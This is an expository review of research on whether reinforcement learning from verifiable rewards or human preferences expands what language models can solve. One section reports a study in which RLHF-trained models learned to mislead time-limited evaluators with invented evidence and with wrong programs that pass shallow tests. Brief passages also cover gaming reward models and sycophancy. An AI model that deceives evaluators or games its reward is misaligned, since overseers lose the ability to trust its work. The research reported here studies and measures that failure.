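Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest math problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model on 23 of its own. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Seven of these were hard for the base model. One was too ambiguous to judge, and the base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of the other six. The trained model did so on four of six.

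These checks show that the base model's rare successes are mostly real. But they cover few competition problems, and it is not always clear whether the model solved a problem or got lucky. In one of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct, the model uses a valid method to count the residents of a town, but writes 1924 where the sum is 2024 and 805 where it is 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

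### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses, did expand what one model could solve, as measured by its success over repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts they tried.

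The way the two methods learn suggests why. Suppose a solution depends on a step to which the model gives a probability of one in 10,000. SFT trains the model on that step directly and raises its score almost as strongly as it can, because SFT pushes hardest on the tokens with the lowest probability. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the step itself before the step can be rewarded, and the chance of that happening in 16 attempts is about 0.16%.

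Comparing the two methods is unfair because distillation adds information from a larger model, R1. R1 had learned largely from checked answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning expanded R1's abilities or only made a much larger base model reliable.

### The argument that reweighting cannot add ability

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, offer a theoretical reason why RLHF can't add abilities to a base model. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. The best possible result of RLHF multiplies each response's old probability by a positive factor that depends on its reward. A probability of zero therefore stays zero, so RLHF can't give the model a capacity that the base model lacked. The argument doesn't depend on where the reward comes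 from, so it would apply equally to RLVR.

The arithmetic is right, but a language model doesn't give any response a probability of exactly zero. Softmax, the function that turns its token scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every probability is positive, however small. By Lv and colleagues' definition, every language model, even an untrained one with random weights, already has the capacity to answer every question. RLHF therefore can't add capacity in this sense, and the theorem can't distinguish a model that will solve a problem from one that never will in practice.

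Sampling rules can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues used a common rule that keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. The model will never produce a solution that needs a discarded token, however many attempts it gets. But training can raise that token's probability past the cutoff, so reweighting alone can make the problem solvable.

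The same formula even predicts that coverage should rise. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the model answers correctly about 96% of the time. Before training, it would probably have failed 256 attempts in a row. The usual test would count this as expansion, although training only reweighted responses the model could already write.

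Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that, at the exact optimum of RLVR, any correct answer with a probability above zero would become more likely. The optimum therefore can't explain why trained models stop solving some problems they could solve before. The explanation has to lie in how training approaches the optimum, with a limited number of attempts at each problem.

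### How training loses rare solutions

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 43% of the time. This rises to 92.3% at a success rate of 1%, and to 98.4% at 0.2%. GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights and making the model's output less varied. Zhou argues that a rare correct solution can disappear in this way before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it, even though the wrong answers to that problem were never rewarded.

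This account predicts losses mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely but not never. Zhou reports this pattern in a study of 3,000 problems. He also tested a remedy in which the base model first attempts each training problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GRPO proceeds as usual. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model on that problem. Over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, this gave better pass@1 and coverage at high numbers of attempts than ordinary GRPO. The method preserves what the base model could already do, and Zhou doesn't claim that it finds new solutions.

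*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model already solves. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't raise its pass@256. The training still shifts probability toward the solutions that happen to come up most often and away from others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

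Their remedy is almost the reverse of Zhou's. It concentrates training on problems that the model solves rarely or never in eight attempts, and drops those it solves four or more times. To learn from a group of attempts that all failed, it gives every wrong response a negative reward without subtracting the group's average. This shifts probability away from the wrong responses the model wrote and towards all others, including correct solutions it hasn't written yet.

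With this method, pass@256 equalled or beat the base model's on all four tests, with some loss in pass@1. The gain was at most 0.4 points on three tests and 10 points on AIME 2025, where 10 points is only three problems. One method protects the hard problems from training and the other trains mostly on them, yet both preserve coverage better than ordinary RLVR. The loss of coverage therefore seems avoidable, but its exact cause is less certain than either paper's explanation suggests.

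Training on human preferences can also cause this problem. The same paper notes that researchers had long observed RLHF reducing the variety of a model's output. Rewards from human preferences and from answer keys both favour some of the model's responses over others, and both can make the other responses less likely to appear.

### Problems gained and lost

Total coverage can fall even when a model learns to solve some new problems, because the total reflects only gains minus losses. The overtraining experiment used 976 problems from three tests outside the training data. The base model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts and failed the other 265. After ordinary RLVR, the model solved 38 of the 265 but failed 152 of the 711.

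Many of these changes could be due to chance. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is low and training doesn't change it. If the model makes 256 attempts before training and 256 after, and only one is correct, that one is equally likely to come before or after. Going from no correct responses to one is therefore little evidence that training helped. If there are five correct responses in total, the probability that all five come after training is only about 3%.

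Of the 38 problems gained, 21 had only one correct response after training, and just three had five or more. Of the 152 lost, 32 had at least five correct responses before training, so the losses are much better established than the gains. More problems were gained earlier in training, with 70 of the 265 solved after the second pass, but again only three had five or more correct responses. The experiment provides some evidence that training expands what the model can solve, but only from a handful of problems in a single training run.

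### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

The open models in these experiments were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, which may leave reinforcement learning little to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling everything the model had learned. (Xiang Yue is not the Yue who led the earlier study.) They generated arithmetic word problems set in places such as zoos and schools, and pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on problems that needed two to ten operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

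In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of two to ten operations. When they trained the model on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were already easy, or so hard that the model almost never solved them, didn't produce these reliable gains. Zhang and colleagues describe the useful problems as lying at the model's "edge of competence".

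The model also needed some relevant knowledge to start with. A further experiment varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems in a second setting. When that share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. The model seems to have learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains, which in practice expands what it can do. However, a tiny model that knows only one kind of arithmetic may not behave like a large model trained on the web.

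In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of more ordinary text. They saved copies along the way and trained them with SFT, reinforcement learning, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly.

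Bansal and colleagues infer that SFT leads to sharpening. They think a model that has seen worked solutions to the training problems mostly refines those solutions, while a model that has not seen any has to explore. Their base models had eight solved examples in the prompt and the trained models had none, so the gains don't come simply from learning to answer questions without examples.

But SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics and found that coverage fell. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference. Yue's base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could end before they do. The starting models also differed greatly. A model that solves 2% of GSM8K problems has much more room to improve than Qwen2.5, which could solve almost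 every problem on easy tests within a few hundred attempts.

The effect was also less consistent than the main result suggests. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve, and reinforcement learning compared less favorably with SFT on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. A model four times the size, pretrained on the original text, gained no more than the small one. When Bansal and colleagues ran SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem instead of one, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, so varied demonstrations can also widen coverage when they are available.

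### Curricula and longer training

If a model can't learn from problems it never solves, a developer can help it solve a few. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the ones near the limit of its ability. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these problems, half just within the limit and half just beyond it, and then trained it with GRPO on problems chosen to be difficult but within its reach.

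Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and the trained models solved the problem in 226 of those. The trained models failed about 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The ratio of gains to losses was far better than in the overtraining experiment.

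These figures may be unreliable. One starting model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt. That is implausibly low for such a model and suggests that many of its responses were cut short or gave answers in the wrong format. If so, training may have produced some of the apparent expansion by correcting these faults. The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 86 problems unsolved before training, but the paper's percentages imply 53.

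The teacher's solutions may also explain some of the gain. The teacher supplied solutions to only about 60 problems, but Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model expands coverage on its own, and the main comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from GRPO's. The result is therefore good evidence that a training procedure built around reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the expansion.

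Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025) for the finding that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. But longer training reduced coverage in Yue's runs, so training length alone can't determine whether coverage grows. The choice of problems and the measures that keep the output varied probably matter more.

The experiments suggest that ordinary RLVR on familiar kinds of mathematics mostly makes models more reliable, and that RLVR can add ability when the problems are just beyond what the model can usually do. All the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show what much larger models would gain from much longer training.

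### What the training signal has to recognize

If reward training mainly makes a model more reliable, human preferences are one of several signals that could work, and there is no particular reason to think them necessary. The model already writes both right and wrong answers, so the signal only has to favour the right ones more often than not. An answer key does this, and so does a human rater who can usually tell which answer is right. When the model's most common answer is correct, a majority vote also works, as does the model's own confidence, which power sampling uses without any training.

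Adding ability requires a much better reward signal than making existing ability reliable, because the signal has to reward correct answers that the model hardly ever gives. A majority vote will reject such an answer because it is rare, and a reward based on the model's confidence will tend to count against it for the same reason. But checking against an answer key can reward it the first time it appears.

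Human raters who knew enough could also recognize a correct solution, but they would seldom see one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a rater who ranks nine of its responses has less than a 1% chance of finding a correct one. A reward model can score far more responses than people can read, but it was trained on comparisons that included almost no such solutions, so it may not score a good one highly.

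When every attempt at a problem is wrong, a check of the final answer gives them all the same score, but a judge comparing them can still prefer the one that got furthest. That preference could lead a model towards a solution it has never reached, provided the judge can tell real progress from reasoning that only looks promising. A program can give this partial credit if it can check the steps; otherwise a person or a model has to judge them. Zhang and colleagues used synthetic problems whose steps a program could check, and they report that rewarding correct steps reduced the model's exploitation of flaws in the reward and made its reasoning more accurate.

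## Problems whose answers cannot be checked automatically

Developers have no answer key for checking whether advice about a difficult boss was sound, whether a poster is well designed, or whether a research plan is worth a year's work. People can often judge these things, at least roughly, so such problems provide the best remaining argument for training on human preferences. The argument depends on how well people recognise good work, and on what happens when a model trains on their mistaken judgements.

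### Recognising what nobody can specify

The modern form of RLHF comes from work on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) begins with the difficulty of writing a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg. A formula based on a robot's sensor readings will probably leave something out, and training may then find behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what its writer wanted. Demonstrations don't always help, because a person can't easily show a robot with a very different body how to move. The team wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it.

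Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, as one later did for InstructGPT. Meanwhile, the robot trained on the model's scores and produced new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright, even though nobody had written a formula for a backflip.

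The researchers made those comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the backflip is more a demonstration than a measurement. To measure how well the method worked, they used tasks with a known score and hid the score from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on people's choices worked better than training on the game's own score. An untrained learner seldom overtakes a car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from, but people gave partial credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

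The team asked people for comparisons rather than scores because the comparisons were more consistent. They also found that people had to keep giving comparisons throughout training. When a reward model for Pong learned only from clips collected at the start, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

A backflip is easy to judge because a person can see all of it in two seconds and knows what it should look like. A research plan takes much longer to read, and its flaws may not show until somebody tries to carry it out.

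### When approval and correctness part

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that RLHF doesn't give a language model a real measure of success (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called the reward model "just a vibe check". It gives high scores to responses raters tend to like, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. A model trained on it for too long learns to game it. He thought nobody had convincingly done "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain, because objective rewards are hard to find there. His examples of such tasks were summarising an article, telling a joke, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, and rewriting Java code in Python.

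The Java example has aged worst, because a developer can run the rewritten program against tests. The other three still have no answer key.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They used two tasks with known answers that people would find hard to check in a limited time. In QuALITY, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In APPS, the model wrote a program for a difficult algorithmic problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write and run their own tests. The team hired 35 experienced readers for QuALITY and ten students with Python experience for APPS, and paid them more for correct judgements.

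For QuALITY, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so it imitated human evaluators by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest official tests. It chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

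RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three experiments. The other results, in per cent, were quite different:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
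| APPS, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

On APPS, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. Approving a correct program lowers the error rate and approving a wrong one raises it, so if correctness had not changed, nearly all the additional approvals would have gone to wrong programs.

Evaluators found the trained model's wrong answers on QuALITY more convincing because it invented better evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one line of argument. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought of. Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). A probe on the model's internal activations did little better than chance at spotting the bad programs, although it had been almost perfect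 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The evaluators had three minutes, too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully. On QuALITY, they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, compared with about half the time for guessing. With more time or better tools, they might have been harder to mislead. Giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough, though, because the first reward model learned from people with no time limit, and evaluators still approved far more wrong answers after the language model was trained with it.

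The APPS experiment has a different weakness as evidence about human preferences, because its reward didn't use them. In effect it was RLVR with a poor set of tests. It suggests that any shallow check, by a person or a program, can teach a model to produce work that looks right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward signal rather than from reinforcement learning.

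The team could see the gap only because the tasks had answer keys. Research plans have no answer key, so if a model trained on human ratings of them began to win more approval, its developer could easily mistake more persuasive plans for better ones.

### Rubrics

A judgement may be harder to fool when the judge has to answer several specific questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good response. A language model wrote each rubric, usually from a reference answer, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, applied it. Suppose criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

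r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

A reward computed from weighted criteria is the same as the ordinary RLVR reward when the only criterion is that the answer matches the key. The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

One of their examples is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical amount), but the initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that calculates the formula's dose correctly and then recommends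 all 780 could still meet the criteria for using the formula and the patient's data. It would then earn 1.7 out of 5.3, about a third of the full reward, for advice that is unsafe according to the reference answer.

Fixed weights can therefore reward the wrong thing. The team got its best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, so the judge decided how much each criterion counted.

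They tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians had written the marking criteria. After training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the prompts, they tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| AI judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
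| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Having a model write down criteria before judging raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0%. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 34.2%, less than a point below the score with physicians' rubrics. Gaps of a point or so mean little, because what looks like the same set-up scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another. Gunjal and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude, from the lower scores of rubrics written without reference answers, that expert guidance is crucial.

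Rubrics move human judgement to an earlier stage. Physicians still defined success by writing the test criteria. Experts supplied some of the reference answers for training, and stronger models supplied others. The researchers also had to choose a judge model, and they compared candidates by checking whether each rated a practitioner-approved answer above a deliberately altered version. Rubrics made judges of every size better at this, and helped small ones most. But GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and marked the main tests, so the trained model may partly have learned which answers this particular judge rates highly.

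### Reasoning before a scored response

Another approach keeps the reward model and changes what the language model does before it answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, noticed that models trained to reason about mathematics did poorly on everyday requests such as outlining an essay or planning meals. They had models write out their reasoning before answering such requests, then scored only the final response with a reward model they describe as trained on human preferences. They call this method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). For each model, they trained another in the same way but without the reasoning, which makes the effect of the reasoning fairly easy to isolate.

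The clearest results come from base models that had no SFT. The table gives average scores on three tests of everyday requests. One of the tests runs from −100 to 100, so an average can be negative.

| Base model | Before training | Reward model, no reasoning | Reward model, with reasoning | Developer's own assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28.4 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 23.1 |

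Most of the improvement came from training with the reward model, and reasoning added about six more points. The training used roughly 7,500 prompts and no demonstrations, yet the resulting models outperformed the assistants that Meta and Alibaba had built from the same base models with far more data.

The training also helped on questions whose answers can be checked. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU knowledge test, Llama rose from 36.6% to 55.2% without reasoning, and Qwen from 63.2% to 71.9%. The training didn't check facts, and a few thousand everyday prompts can't teach much law or biology, so it seems to have drawn out knowledge the models already had. Llama still scored well below Meta's assistant, which reached 70.0%.

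The best RLMT model, which started from Meta's assistant version of Llama, averaged 54.1 on the three tests and one of creative writing, slightly above GPT-4o's 53.2. This is surprising for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it may be due as much to the tests, which language models judge, as to the model. On ArenaHardV2, the test with the most mathematics and programming, it scored 22.9 and GPT-4o scored 32.1. Reasoning brought the largest gains on tests where success means writing a response that a judge likes, and it slightly lowered the model's MMLU-Redux score, to 70.0% from its partner's 71.7%.

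RLMT still measures success by what human raters preferred. Reasoning gives the model more opportunity to meet that standard, including any part of it that rewards looking right. Wen and colleagues' models did not reason at length before answering, so it would be useful to repeat their experiment with models that do.

### Written feedback

Written criticism can show a model what was wrong with its response, which a score alone doesn't do. But most users want a good first response and won't write a criticism to get one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used criticism only during training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted a problem, a much larger Qwen model criticised the attempt, and Llama tried again after receiving the criticism.

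One method trains Llama to produce its revised response from the original problem alone. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of eight first attempts is right, and after criticism all eight revisions are right. If GRPO were applied to the revisions alone, the model would learn nothing, since they all have the same reward. But the first attempts' average reward is 0.125, so each revision has an advantage of 0.875 and the model can learn from all eight. The other method trains Llama to predict the criticism, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

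The table shows the models' scores on their first attempt, without any criticism. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The first three rows are in per cent, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO with rewards only | Learning from revisions | Learning to predict criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
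| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (many kinds of writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The content of the criticism mattered, since learning from revisions worked much less well when the team replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the student, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model. Learning from revisions beat GRPO by about two points on stories, the kind of writing the model had practised, but by only 0.8 on WritingBench.

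No person wrote any of the criticism. Answer keys and programs determined which answers to the puzzles and mathematics problems were correct, while language models both criticized and scored the stories. People only chose those models and wrote their instructions. The experiment shows that criticism can raise the score a model gives a story, but not whether human readers would also rate the story higher.

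Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, did not need a stronger critic. Their teacher can be the same model as the student because it is also given the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. It gives hints without revealing the answer (a check flagged leaks in about 0.3% of cases), and the student earns a reward if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns. The team used only checkable problems, to avoid the ambiguity of judging other kinds, so answer keys and tests alone determine success.

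What the student learned carried over to other subjects. After training on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 56% of a set of linguistic puzzles with a teacher's help, compared with 42% before. Reinforcement learning on single attempts left the score at 42%. Among ten tasks tried without a teacher, the score for navigating mazes rose from 75.0 to 87.5, but scores on the tasks closest to giving advice rose less: from 29.3 to 32.5 for finding out what a user wants, and from 69.3 to 69.6 for recommending films.

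The method could still help indirectly with uncheckable problems. A person who can see that a plan is bad can say why, and a model that makes good use of corrections can then improve it. Human judgement would then come from the user during the conversation, by the user's own standard, instead of being built in during training. Klissarov and colleagues themselves ask whether such training might encourage sycophancy. Their teacher model had access to the solution, so its corrections were presumably sound most of the time, and training did little to teach the student model when to reject one.

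### Comparisons in 2026

Rubrics can themselves be learned from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's choices between long research reports to train a model that writes a rubric for each request. These rubrics predicted people's choices better than general rubrics written by people. When human preferences were the only reward, the rubrics agreed with people's choices about 65% of the time, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding rewards for format and for a language model's rating of quality helped only a little, and the paper describes human preference as the primary signal. So researchers still relied on people to set the standard for a task very close to writing a research plan.

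Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF, though the preference comparisons may come from a model instead of people, as in R1's final stage.

Developers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro's writing in Chinese with that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 66% of 527 comparisons of reports and lost 31%, while on 51 news stories it won 53% and lost 43%. These results are not evidence about which preferences, if any, went into the model's training.
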